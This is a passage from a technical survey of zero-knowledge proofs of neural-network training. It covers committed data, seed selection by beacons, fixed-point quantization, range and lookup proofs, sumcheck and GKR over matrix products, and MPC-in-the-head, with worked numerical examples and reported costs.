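With the false errors, the left side is 0 and the right side is $-0.9 + 1.1r$, so the company passes the check only if $r = 9/11$. In a large field, the chance of this is negligible.

A bigger gap is that nothing proves that the columns used in training and the records submitted for matching come from the same table. The training proof uses a separate set of commitments, one for each column, so a company could train on stolen records and submit innocent ones for matching. Sharma assumes that it doesn't, and calls this the most important problem for future work (a later section discusses how to match commitments across tools). The company also selects each batch itself, using a hidden list that should have a 1 for each chosen record and a 0 for the rest. None of the five parts of the step proof checks that the entries are 0 or 1,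 so the company could apparently count one record fifty times and ignore another.

Proving a training step on 256 records with 23 features takes about 3 seconds, and checking the proof takes half a second. Sharma extrapolates that proving 100 steps on 30,000 records would take about 10 hours. In a test with 4,096 training records, the auditor correctly identified every record from the bank, but the test included no forged proofs. The protocol also makes the weights public, which the company in the hospital example would refuse.

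### Answering questions after the training

Commitments are also useful long after a training run has ended. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The company commits to its data, proves the training batch by batch and publishes a commitment to the final weights. A user can later request any function of the data and weights, and the company publishes the result with a proof that it computed it from the committed values.

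For example, a regulator could ask how many of the patients were children. Zero knowledge does not protect the answers themselves, so the company has to refuse a request for an individual patient's record. It also has to watch for a series of individually harmless questions that together reveal such a record.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small recommender system and on versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. They adapted the classifier to three new tasks, using the rounded arithmetic that the proofs require:

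| Task | Training images | Accuracy with ZkAudit | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% |

The recommender, trained on about 900,000 film ratings, was as accurate as with ordinary training. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds for a full-size MobileNet, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. For whole runs, the training was done in full, but the cost of the proofs was only estimated from the rental price of a cloud machine. The cheapest run within 1% of ordinary accuracy came to an estimated 282 dollars, or about 220 machine-hours.

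The paper's headline prices of 10 and 108 dollars are for single questions, not for proving the training. Checking where the recommender ranks a particular film, accurate to within 1%, costs about 10 dollars and can reveal censorship. A copyright check of the 1,020 flower pictures costs 108 dollars. Asking how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions costs 8,456 dollars because the company has to train it twice. The copyright check covers only the committed pictures, so if the starting weights come from a public pre-trained network, it doesn't cover the pictures used to train that network.

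Later work has extended parts of this design. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), which shares an author with ZkAudit, produces proofs of single answers up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system, but does not cover training. The language-model tests of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, also start from committed weights. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that linked every stage from the raw data to the final answer.

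### Who chooses the random seed

A training program usually derives all its random choices from one number, the *seed*. Tan and colleagues measured how much influence a company gains by training with many seeds and proving only the run it likes. For each of five data sets, they trained a logistic regression model with one seed and then 1,000 more models with other seeds and identical settings. Where the original model gave a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55, they counted the share of test cases for which at least one other seed reversed the prediction. This share was 1.5% on a heart data set, 3.3% and 3.7% on two others, and 13.4% and 13.5% on two chess data sets. For probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, it was between 43% and 49%.

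No single model reversed all of these predictions, because different seeds affect different cases. The figures apply to a company that searches for a seed to change the prediction for one particular person. A probability of 0.56 is also a low threshold for calling a prediction "confident". On the other hand, the experiment covers only logistic regression. Training a deep network can lead to many different minima, so the choice of seed could well matter more there.

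The regulator can stop the search by supplying the seed itself. Tan and colleagues object that the regulator then has to contact the company before training, and that other verifiers who do not trust this regulator would each need a separate training run. The joint draw in Confidential-DPproof, described earlier, has the same drawbacks. They seem minor when there is only one network and one regulator.

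With many verifiers, a public *beacon* works better. This is a service that publishes fresh random numbers at announced times. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a pattern from NIST's beacon project that would suit training. The company first publishes a statement $S$, which here would contain the commitments and the declared procedure. When the beacon later publishes a value $R$, everyone can compute

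$$\text{seed} = \text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R)$$

where the bars mean that the two values are joined together. Committing before training is not enough without the later $R$. A company that already holds the records could train in private as often as it liked, and then publish the commitments that fit its favourite run. The drawbacks are that training has to wait for the beacon and that everyone has to trust whoever runs it.

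A hash can supply the seed without an outside service. For example, ZkAudit can derive the batch order from the root of the Merkle tree if no beacon is available. Tan and colleagues point out that whoever makes the commitment can redraw its random part until the hash gives a convenient seed. Hashing the records themselves prevents this, but the company then has to prove that the seed matches the committed records, which adds significant work. If the company controls the data, it could also get a new seed by changing one unimportant record.

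In our example, the hospital group makes the commitment, so the company cannot redraw the salts unless the two collude. The company can still exploit the settings. If the hash covers them, the company can get a new seed by changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.010001. If the hash does not cover them, the company knows the seed in advance and can search for settings that work well with it. A hash therefore prevents this manipulation only if the company also cannot choose the settings.

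*zkUnlearner* (2025), which covers proofs that a trainer has removed data from a model, uses a *verifiable random function* to select batches. The trainer computes the random values with a secret key, and others can check that it did so correctly. The trainer has to register the key in advance, because otherwise it could try many keys and choose the batches it prefers. The paper's selection rule also has a mistake. It divides the random value by one less than the number of records and takes the remainder, so with four records it can only give 0, 1 or 2 and never selects one of them.

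Even with a beacon, the company can abandon a disappointing run and register a new one, so the regulator has to count registrations. For convex models, optimum vicinity largely avoids this problem. When Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within 0.01 of the optimum, none reversed a confident prediction, but at a distance of 0.1, up to 3.1% of these predictions changed. For the hospital's deep network, a single registration followed by a seed from the regulator or a beacon is the better choice.

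### When the design is secret

So far the declared procedure has been public, but the company may consider its network design or training recipe as valuable as the weights. ZkAudit reveals the design, and Liang and colleagues also require the trainer to declare it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that many systems for proving inference also reveal the design. Some newer ones hide it, but this usually makes the proof more complex and allows fewer shortcuts that depend on a known design.

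In principle, the company could also commit to its recipe and prove that a general-purpose circuit ran it on the committed records. The regulator would then know only that some recipe produced the network, and that recipe could output a stolen set of weights without using the patients' records. The company would have to prove more about the recipe, such as that it uses only approved types of layer and that every record enters the loss. Alternatively, an inspector bound to secrecy could read the recipe and sign the commitment to it.

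A network's design may leak even when the proof hides it. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked two systems that prove inference, using an ordinary program that ran on the same processor as the prover but could not read the prover's memory. The program repeatedly timed its own memory accesses, whose speed depends on the prover's use of the shared cache. From these timings, the attack identified layer types with 98.6% accuracy and their settings with 93.2% accuracy. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with connections that skip layers, it recovered the complete layout in 83.3% of trials. It did not recover the weights.

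Proofs of training could be even more exposed, because the prover works through the same layers for every batch and so gives an attacker many more chances to measure. Deng and colleagues did not test this. Their defence makes groups of layers look alike from outside and adds 53% to the total running time in a prototype. A company with its own hardware could instead run the prover on a machine it doesn't share.

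## Turning training into finite-field arithmetic

With its inputs fixed, the company has to express the training procedure as additions and multiplications in a finite field. But chips train networks using floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number is $s \cdot 2^e$, where $s$ holds the leading digits and $e$ sets the size. The arithmetic is inexact because the chip rounds the result of every operation to a number that the format can hold. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), PyTorch and TensorFlow, two mainstream machine-learning libraries, typically use 32 bits per number, and specialized chips may use 16 or 8.

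A finite field has no rounding, and its elements are not ordered by size. They are also wide, at 31 to 64 bits in some recent proof systems and about 256 bits in those based on elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues say that, until very recently, provers did not use the chip circuits built for fast low-precision matrix multiplication. All the provers they measured first convert the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point numbers, a step called *quantization*.

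### One multiplication

The usual encoding multiplies each number by a fixed scale, here $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, and rounds to the nearest integer. A negative integer $-n$ becomes $p - n$ in the integers modulo a prime $p$. In the two-patient training step, the second weight rose by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, where 0.1 was the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the new encoding,

$$0.1 \to 6554, \qquad 0.8 \to 52429, \qquad 6554 \times 52429 = 343{,}619{,}666$$

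Both factors are scaled by $2^{16}$, so their product is scaled by $2^{32}$. Dividing the product by $2^{16}$ and rounding gives 5243, which represents about 0.080002.

If the company skipped this division, the scale would grow with every multiplication until the numbers no longer fitted in the field. At a scale of $2^{16}$, multiplying sixteen ones together gives $2^{256}$. *Bionetta* (2025) uses a toy case, 0.2 × −0.3 with a scale of 32 in the integers modulo 9967. The factors become 6 and −10, and their product, −60, stands for −0.059. Multiplying twice more by 0.9, which becomes 29, should give −50,460. But this field can only represent integers from −4983 to 4983, so the result wraps round to −625, which stands for −0.0006 instead of −0.048.

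The company also has to prove the rescaling, because division in a field does not round. Modulo 7, for example, 5 divided by 2 is 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 = 5. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* describes the same gap in decimal terms: earlier techniques could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, but not that the result rounds to 2.46. The prover can fill the gap by supplying a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ with

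$$343{,}619{,}666 = 65{,}536\,q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 65{,}536$$

The correct values are $q = 5243$ and $r = 14{,}418$. (This rounds down; adding 32,768 to the product first would round to the nearest integer.) The equation alone doesn't prove that the division was done correctly, because $q = 0$ and $r = 343{,}619{,}666$ also satisfy it, and with those values the company could leave the weight unchanged. Restricting only $r$ is not enough either, because for $r = 14{,}419$, division in the field gives a very large $q$ that satisfies the equation. The prover therefore needs a *range proof* for both numbers, showing that each lies between agreed limits.

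A matrix multiplication needs only one rescaling per output entry, because the prover can sum all the products for that entry at scale $2^{32}$ and then rescale the total.

### Splitting numbers into bits

One way to prove that $r$ is below 65,536 is to write it as sixteen bits:

$$r = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 2^{15}b_{15}, \qquad b_i(b_i - 1) = 0$$

The second equation forces each $b_i$ to be 0 or 1, so the sum cannot leave the range.

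Range proofs also make it possible to handle ReLU, a common choice for the function $f$ between layers. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so in the backward pass it either lets a gradient through or blocks it. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, prove both directions together. For each input $z$, the prover commits to a sign bit $s$ and an absolute value $m$. With $a$ as the output, $g_a$ as the gradient arriving from the next layer and $g_z$ as the gradient passed back, the conditions are

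$$z = (2s-1)\,m, \qquad a = s\,m, \qquad g_z = s\,g_a$$

The verifier combines the three errors using powers of one random number and checks that the total is zero. Since the same bit appears in all three equations, the company cannot treat an input as negative in the prediction and positive in the gradient.

For example, $z = -0.3$ becomes −19,661. The honest prover sets $s = 0$ and $m = 19{,}661$, and both the output and the returned gradient are zero. To claim that the input is positive, a dishonest prover would need $s = 1$ and $m = p - 19{,}661$, which is far too large for the range proof. But when $z$ is exactly zero, which is common after rounding, both values of $s$ satisfy the equations, so the prover could choose whether to block the gradient. A range proof that $m - 1 + s$ is not negative would force $s = 1$ in this case.

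Some earlier systems avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with the square function or another polynomial. This makes the proof easier, but the regulator then gets a different kind of network from the ones developers normally use.

### Looking values up in a table

Sixteen bits for every rescaled number add a lot to the witness. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) suggests using larger digits. A 16-bit number has two digits in base 256, and the prover can show that each digit is valid by showing that it appears in a table of the numbers 0 to 255. This takes a *lookup argument*, which *Certified but Private* (2026) defines as a proof that every entry of a committed private list appears in a public table.

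Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use lookup arguments to prove the fine-tuning (further training) of language models. The prover commits to its private values $s_i$ and to a count $c_j$ of how often each table entry $t_j$ occurs among them. The verifier then draws a random $\beta$, and the prover shows that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

Suppose the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the private values are 1, 3, 1. The counts are 0, 2, 0, 1, and both sides equal $2/(\beta+1) + 1/(\beta+3)$. If one of the values were 5, the left side would contain $1/(\beta+5)$. No choice of counts could produce that term on the right, so the two sides could agree for only a few values of $\beta$. The verifier uses sumcheck, which the next section explains, to check the sums without going through every term.

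For a function, the table contains pairs of inputs and outputs, and a random number $\rho$ merges each pair into the single value $x + \rho y$. The prover can then look up functions that would be expensive to build from additions and multiplications. One is the exponential in softmax, which turns the scores for several diagnoses into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The prover looks up each exponential, adds them, looks up the reciprocal of the sum and multiplies. If $g_i$ is the gradient for $p_i$, the gradient for the score $z_i$ is

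$$p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j g_j p_j\Big)$$

This needs only multiplications, additions and rescaling, because the proof already covers the probabilities.

Normalization layers keep the values inside a network at a similar size. RMSNorm, a common type, multiplies each of $n$ values $x_i$ by $u = 1/\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + c}$, where $c$ is a small constant. The prover looks up the inverse square root once and can reuse it in the gradient:

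$$u\,g_i - \frac{u^3 x_i}{n}\sum_j g_j x_j$$

Training is sensitive to the table's accuracy because the second term cubes $u$, which turns a 1% error in $u$ into an error of about 3% in that term.

### How large a table?

A table that covers every possible $B$-bit input has $2^B$ entries, or 256 for 8 bits, 65,536 for 16 and over four billion for 32. Xia and colleagues note that a lookup argument needs more resources as the table size and the number of lookups grow.

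Designers therefore have to divide a limited number of bits between range and precision. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a language model's answers were computed correctly, changes the scale from one operation to the next. It uses steps of about 0.00003 for normalized values, which lie between −1 and 1, about 0.0005 for the scores entering softmax, which lie between −8 and 8, and about 0.002 for sums of squares, which go up to 64. Akgül and colleagues instead approximate the inverse square root with a table of selected points joined by straight lines, and they include a check on the slope.

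In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) tested how much precision nine language models need to answer well. Rounding the intermediate values did more damage than rounding the weights. In several large models, the main cause was the table of inverse square roots in RMSNorm, and enlarging that table alone nearly restored the original quality. Smaller tables did not always make proving proportionally faster, so making every table as small as possible may gain little. The tests kept some operations, including the calculation of attention scores, in floating point. They also left out gradients, so a training proof could well need more precision than these results suggest.

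### Does the network still learn?

There is less evidence about training. The image classifiers that ZkAudit adapted to new tasks (see the previous section) lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy in rounded arithmetic. *ZKBoost* (2026) found no loss beyond statistical error, but it trains collections of decision trees, which do not learn through thousands of tiny changes to weights. Neither result shows that a large network can learn from scratch in fixed-point arithmetic.

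The main risk is that small weight updates round to zero. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and the average gradient for some weight is 0.005, so the weight should change by 0.000005. At scale $2^{16}$ the learning rate and gradient become 66 and 328, and their product is 21,648. This is less than half of 65,536, so rescaling rounds it to zero. If the gradient stays the same for 10,000 steps, the weight should move by 0.05 but does not move at all. A 32-bit floating-point weight near 0.1 would change at each step, because neighbouring numbers there are only about 0.000000007 apart.

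The company could store the weights at scale $2^{32}$, add the product without rescaling it, and round only the copy that it uses for the next prediction. This requires larger range proofs. The company could instead round at random, here upwards with a probability of 0.33 (21,648 divided by 65,536), so that the weight moves by the right amount on average. *QUOTIENT* (2019), an early system in which two parties train a network together, normalizes the gradients and then rounds them at random, partly because the extra randomness may help the network with unfamiliar data. In a proof of training, the random numbers would have to come from the agreed seed, because otherwise the company could choose whether to round each number up or down.

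### The same program, different bits

A fixed-point proof certifies only the fixed-point computation. If the company trained its network in floating point, it could not use this method to prove that run afterwards, because training in fixed point would almost certainly produce slightly different weights. It would have to train the network in fixed point and submit that version for approval.

In return, the company gets a result that anyone can reproduce, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. A floating-point total can depend on the order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Working from left to right and rounding down gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$, while subtracting first gives 1.

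Training involves sums of thousands of products. It usually runs on graphics processors, which divide these sums among many parallel units. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that programmers usually cannot control the order of these operations, so the same program can give different results even on the same hardware. A different chip may also divide the sums differently.

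A difference in the last digit of a weight hardly matters to a doctor, but the regulator compares commitments, and changing one bit gives a completely different hash. If the regulator repeated the training and got a different hash, it could not tell whether the company had cheated or used a different chip. Declaring the network design would not solve this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks, omits implementation details that affect rounding. The declared procedure would also have to specify the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations.

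Rounding more coarsely can hide many small differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) rounds to the nearest 32-bit value that ends in a chosen number of zeros. Two almost equal results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and a later section discusses what ruling this out requires.

The company could also prove the floating-point operations directly. For each addition, the circuit would have to compare the exponents, shift the digits of the smaller number, add, shift again and round, using range proofs or lookups for these steps. Yoon and colleagues estimate that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving a language model's answers more than 1,200 times slower than with quantization. For training, this seems infeasible at present, although a later section describes a proposed virtual machine that would need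 such proofs only for a sample of the steps.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Bitan and colleagues take another approach and dispense with the finite field. In their version of sumcheck, the prover and verifier both calculate with rounded real or complex numbers, and the verifier accepts two results as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance, which starts at $\delta$ and shrinks in later rounds. An honest prover always passes if the rounding errors in single operations are small enough compared with $\delta$. If the claimed sum is wrong by more than $\Delta$, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most

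$$\frac{vd}{N} + 2^v\left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c}$$

Here the sum has $2^v$ terms, $d$ is the degree of the polynomial being summed, and $N$ is the number of possible challenges. The constant $c$ is about $3d$ for real numbers and $2d$ for complex ones. Exact sumcheck has only the first term. The second term arises because a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance, so it no longer needs one lucky challenge.

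This approach requires very precise arithmetic. For the inner product of two lists of $2^{30}$ numbers, Bitan and colleagues calculate that $\Delta$ must be $2^{111}$ times as large as $\delta$ to limit the cheater's chance of success to one half. Reducing the chance to less than $2^{-30}$ takes a factor of $2^{227}$. Even for the weaker guarantee, a regulator willing to accept an error of $2^{-16}$ in the sum would need calculations accurate to at least 127 binary places. Software can reach this precision by combining ordinary floating-point numbers, but that takes more computation than the 16- or 32-bit arithmetic that the chips use for training.

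Turning the conversation into a single file with the Fiat-Shamir transformation makes cheating easier, because the company can retry each round until it gets a helpful challenge. In the same example, with a factor of $2^{227}$, the theorem for complex numbers only limits the chance of a helpful challenge to about 0.15 per round. Lowering this bound to $2^{-30}$ would take a factor of about $2^{1860}$. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to their bound. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would restore security without more precision, but this is known only in a special case. They did not build the system, and they left its extension to whole circuits, along with commitments that tolerate approximation, for future work.

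A year later, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended this to circuits in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. Their theorem has two thresholds, $\Delta_0 < \Delta$. If the claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact one, an honest prover always succeeds. If it is off by more than $\Delta$, every prover, however much computing power it has, fails except with a small, chosen probability. The theorem gives no guarantee for errors between the two thresholds.

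The number of bits separating the thresholds grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. A training run is extremely deep because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In a ten-layer network, each step has about twenty matrix multiplications in sequence, so 10,000 steps have about 200,000. Proving such a run as one circuit would probably require far too much precision.

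Das and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version, but it requires interaction with the verifier, so the company could use it to convince the regulator but could not give the transcript to a foreign regulator as proof. The circuits consist only of additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial substitutes or a further protocol. The paper contains theorems and bounds on running time, but no implementation.

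The company could keep the precision manageable by proving each training step separately, but every step would then have its own tolerance. Bitan and colleagues warn that a prover who controls the direction of the errors can exploit them, so someone has to work out the worst damage they could do. A company that could shift a weight by 0.000001 at each step could move it by 0.01 over 10,000 steps, or further if later training amplified the change. The same applies to the finite-field system of Akgül and colleagues, which accepts each result within a margin for rounding. With exact rescaling and a fixed rounding rule, each product has only one acceptable result, so the company can't control the direction of the errors.

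## Proving one gradient update

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication. For a batch of 1,024 patients and a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the forward pass takes about a billion multiplications and the backward pass about two billion more. The regulator cannot repeat them without the records and the weights. *Sumcheck*, a protocol from the early 1990s, lets the regulator check a whole matrix product at one random point, in ten short rounds. The company first has to turn its matrices into polynomials.

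### Matrices as polynomials

A computer can label the entries of a table with bits. In a 2 × 2 matrix $M$, one bit $x$ picks the row and another bit $y$ picks the column. The *multilinear extension* of the matrix is the polynomial

$$\tilde M(x,y) = (1-x)(1-y)\,M_{00} + (1-x)\,y\,M_{01} + x(1-y)\,M_{10} + xy\,M_{11}$$

For $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, every term vanishes except $M_{10}$, so the polynomial reproduces the matrix. But $x$ and $y$ can now also be 3 or 5 or any other element of the field. For a table $T$ with $n$ index bits, the general form is

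$$\tilde T(x) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} \beta(x,b)\,T(b), \qquad \beta(x,b) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(b_i x_i + (1-b_i)(1-x_i)\big)$$

If two tables differ in even one entry, their extensions over a field with $p$ elements agree on only a small fraction of all points, at most $n/p$. Comparing the extensions at one random point is therefore nearly as good as comparing every entry of the tables.

### One matrix product

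Suppose the rows of $A$ hold a layer's inputs for two patients, $B$ holds the weights, and the company claims that the outputs are $C = AB$. The arithmetic is modulo 97:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

If the claim is true, then for every $x$ and $y$

$$\tilde C(x,y) = \tilde A(x,0)\,\tilde B(0,y) + \tilde A(x,1)\,\tilde B(1,y)$$

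The regulator picks the random point (3, 5). On the left, the four weights are 8, −10, −12 and 15, so

$$\tilde C(3,5) = 8\cdot 19 - 10\cdot 22 - 12\cdot 43 + 15\cdot 50 = 166$$

which is 69 modulo 97. On the right, $\tilde A(3,0) = 7$, $\tilde A(3,1) = 8$, $\tilde B(0,5) = 10$ and $\tilde B(1,5) = 12$, and 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 is also 166.

If the company changes the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51, the left side becomes 181, or 84 modulo 97. The right side is still 69, so the check fails. The change would pass the check only if the regulator picked $x = 0$ or $y = 0$, which covers 193 of the 9,409 possible points, or about 2%. In a field with around $2^{255}$ elements, the chance is negligible.

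With 1,024 inputs instead of two, the right side would have 1,024 terms, and the regulator would need two values for each. Sumcheck avoids this. The company replaces the 0 and 1 in the middle by a variable $t$ and sends the coefficients of

$$g(t) = \tilde A(3,t)\,\tilde B(t,5) = (7+t)(10+2t) = 70 + 24t + 2t^2$$

The regulator checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166$, then picks a random value for $t$, say 4. Since $g(4) = 198$, which is 4 modulo 97, the company now has to show that $\tilde A(3,4)\,\tilde B(4,5)$ is 4. It claims that the factors are 11 and 18, whose product is 198. The regulator still has to check one claim about $A$ and one about $B$.

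A company that had changed $C$ would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 84, such as $70 + 39t + 2t^2$. At $t = 4$, however, this polynomial gives 64 instead of the true value, 4, so the company would also have to lie about $A$ or $B$. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the company could avoid this second lie for at most two values of $t$.

For a longer sum, the same exchange happens once per index bit. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies the method to language models, gives the general form. Suppose the prover wants to show that a polynomial $f$ adds up to $H$ over all bit strings of length $v$. In round $j$ it sets the first $j-1$ variables to the earlier challenges, $r_1$ to $r_{j-1}$, and leaves the next variable open as $t$. It then adds up $f$ over all values $b$ of the remaining bits and sends the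 result:

$$g_j(t) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^{v-j}} f(r_1,\dots,r_{j-1},\,t,\,b)$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1) = H$, and in each later round that $g_j(0)+g_j(1) = g_{j-1}(r_{j-1})$. At the end it needs the value of $f$ at a single point. An inner dimension of 1,024 takes ten rounds with three coefficients each, so the verifier receives 30 numbers instead of redoing a billion multiplications.

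The regulator doesn't have $A$ or $B$, so it cannot check the 11 and the 18 itself. The company therefore uses a *polynomial commitment*, which fixes a whole table and later lets the company prove the value of the table's extension at any point without showing the table. The messages also reveal information about the private data. The equation $\tilde A(3,4) = 11$ is linear in the entries of $A$, and with enough such equations the regulator could solve for the patients' data. In the version of sumcheck that Garg and colleagues use, the prover first commits to a random polynomial $q$ and announces its sum. The verifier then picks a random $c$, and they run the check on $q$ plus $c$ times the real polynomial, so that $q$ masks the private values.

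### From layer to layer

The claim $\tilde A(3,4) = 11$ has the same form as the claim about $C$ that started the example. If $A$ is the output of an earlier layer, the company doesn't need to commit to it. The two sides can run another sumcheck, which turns the claim about $A$ into claims about that layer's inputs and weights, and repeat this until the only claims left are about committed tables (usually called *tensors* in papers, whatever their number of dimensions). This is the GKR method, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The language-model test by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, follows this chain of claims through one forward pass. It leaves out the backward pass and the weight update because every training step would add both to the proof.

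A proof of training must include them. $A_0$ holds the measurements of the patients in the batch and $Y$ holds their diagnoses, with one row per patient. For a network with ReLU between its layers, the proof needs the equations below, which follow zkDL by Sun and colleagues and use squared error. $S_k$ has a 1 wherever the input to ReLU is negative and a 0 elsewhere. The equations omit the rescaling from the previous section.

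| Part of the step | Equation | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Forward through the weights | $Z_k = A_{k-1}W_k^{\top}$ | The batch $A_0$ and the weights $W_k$ |
| Forward through ReLU | $A_k = (1-S_k)\odot Z_k$ | The bits of $Z_k$, including $S_k$ |
| Error at the output | $\Delta_L = Z_L - Y$ | The diagnoses $Y$ |
| Backward through the weights | $H_k = \Delta_{k+1}W_{k+1}$ | Nothing new |
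| Backward through ReLU | $\Delta_k = (1-S_k)\odot H_k$ | The bits of $H_k$ |
| Gradient for the weights | $G_k = \Delta_k^{\top}A_{k-1}$ | The gradient $G_k$ |
| Update | $W_k^{\text{new}} = W_k - \frac{\eta}{B}G_k$ | The new weights |

Three of the seven rows are matrix products, so the regulator can check them as above. The transposes cost nothing, because transposing a matrix only swaps the two variables of its extension. For the entrywise products, the company proves at a random point $u$ that

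$$\tilde\Delta_k(u) = \sum_b \beta(u,b)\,\big(1-S_k(b)\big)\,H_k(b)$$

which is a sumcheck too. The remaining rows only add or subtract tables, and the extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions.

A GKR-style proof works through the table from bottom to top. A claim about the new weights at a random point splits into one about the old weights and one about the gradient. The gradient claim reduces to claims about the errors $\Delta_k$ and the activations $A_{k-1}$. The claims about the errors reduce through the later layers to claims about the output, which reduce through the forward pass to claims about the patients' measurements.

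Some tables turn up several times on the way. The forward pass, the backward pass and the update all use $W_k$, so the regulator can end up with claims about it at three different points. For two claims at points $u$ and $v$, the prover can merge them with a random $\rho$:

$$\tilde W_k(u) + \rho\,\tilde W_k(v) = \sum_b \big(\beta(u,b) + \rho\,\beta(v,b)\big)\,W_k(b)$$

One more sumcheck turns this into a single claim at a new point, so the company opens the commitment only once. Because both passes are checked against the same commitment, the company cannot make predictions with one set of weights and compute gradients with another.

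### 512 imaginary parties

Matrix products suit sumcheck, but rounding and activation functions do not. Garg and colleagues, who built the first practical proof of training in 2023, handle these operations with a technique called *MPC-in-the-head*. It borrows secure multi-party computation, but there is only one real participant. The prover imagines a group of parties, gives each of them shares of the secret data and carries out all of their work on its own computer:

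1. The prover splits the data and weights among 512 imaginary parties.
2. It runs the joint computation and records each party's *view*, which consists of the party's shares and the messages it receives.
3. It commits to all the views.
4. The verifier picks some of the parties at random, and the prover opens their views.
5. The verifier checks that these parties followed the protocol and that their messages match.

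The opened views contain too few shares to reveal anything about the data. The prover doesn't know in advance which parties the verifier will pick, and a false computation leaves errors in many views, so the verifier will almost certainly find one. With Garg and colleagues' settings, the verifier opens about 64 views, and a cheating prover passes this part of the check with a probability of about $2^{-64}$. Fiat-Shamir lets the prover retry in private, which raises its overall chance of passing. Garg and colleagues set the security of their polynomial commitments at 115 bits.

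The shares are points on a polynomial. To share the number 5 modulo 97, the prover could choose a random line that equals 5 at position 0, such as $5 + 3t$, and hand out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. For the number 4 and the line $4 + 6t$, the shares are 10, 16 and 22. If each party multiplies its two shares, the products lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is 5 × 4 = 20. Each party can add up many such products on its own before sending anything. To compute one patient's score from 1,024 measurements, each party therefore sends a single message, which is no larger than it would be for ten measurements. Garg and colleagues save more space by packing 64 secrets into each polynomial.

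Rescaling also takes little work. The parties hold shares of a random mask, add it to the value they want to round, and reveal the sum. The mask hides the value, and the parties use their shares of the mask's low digits to remove the unwanted digits without splitting the value into bits. They use the same method to find which of the activation function's three linear pieces applies.

The result of this kind of rounding, however, depends on the mask. If the mask is random, 1.1 rounds to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 2 with probability 0.1. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover supplies the masks and proves that they lie in the right range, but apparently not that they are random. For example, the product 343,619,666 from the previous section lies between 5243 and 5244 after division by 65,536. It becomes 5243 if the low part of the mask is 0, and 5244 if the low part is 60,000. A company could therefore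 choose the direction of each rounding error, unless the regulator supplies the masks or the seed for them.

Garg and colleagues reveal only the messages in each opened party's view, because the view also includes shares of every record, and revealing those would make the proof about as large as the data. They add succinct proofs that each opened party did its local computation correctly. The prover must also share the data in two layouts, by rows and by columns, because computing $Xw$ uses one and computing $X^{\top}(f(Xw)-y)$ uses the other. A separate *data check* proves that both layouts contain the same committed records.

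They tested the system on 262,144 records with 1,024 features, about 4 gigabytes in all, using a single processor thread:

| Phase | Proving | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline (before the data arrive) | Not implemented | Not implemented | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | 3,690 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5.3 MB |
| Online (the training itself) | 518 seconds | 24 seconds | 196 MB |

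Ordinary training on these records takes about one second, so the online phase takes about 518 times as long, or about 4,200 times as long with the data checks. Neither figure includes the offline phase, for which there are no timings. The company can reuse the data checks when it trains another model on the same records.

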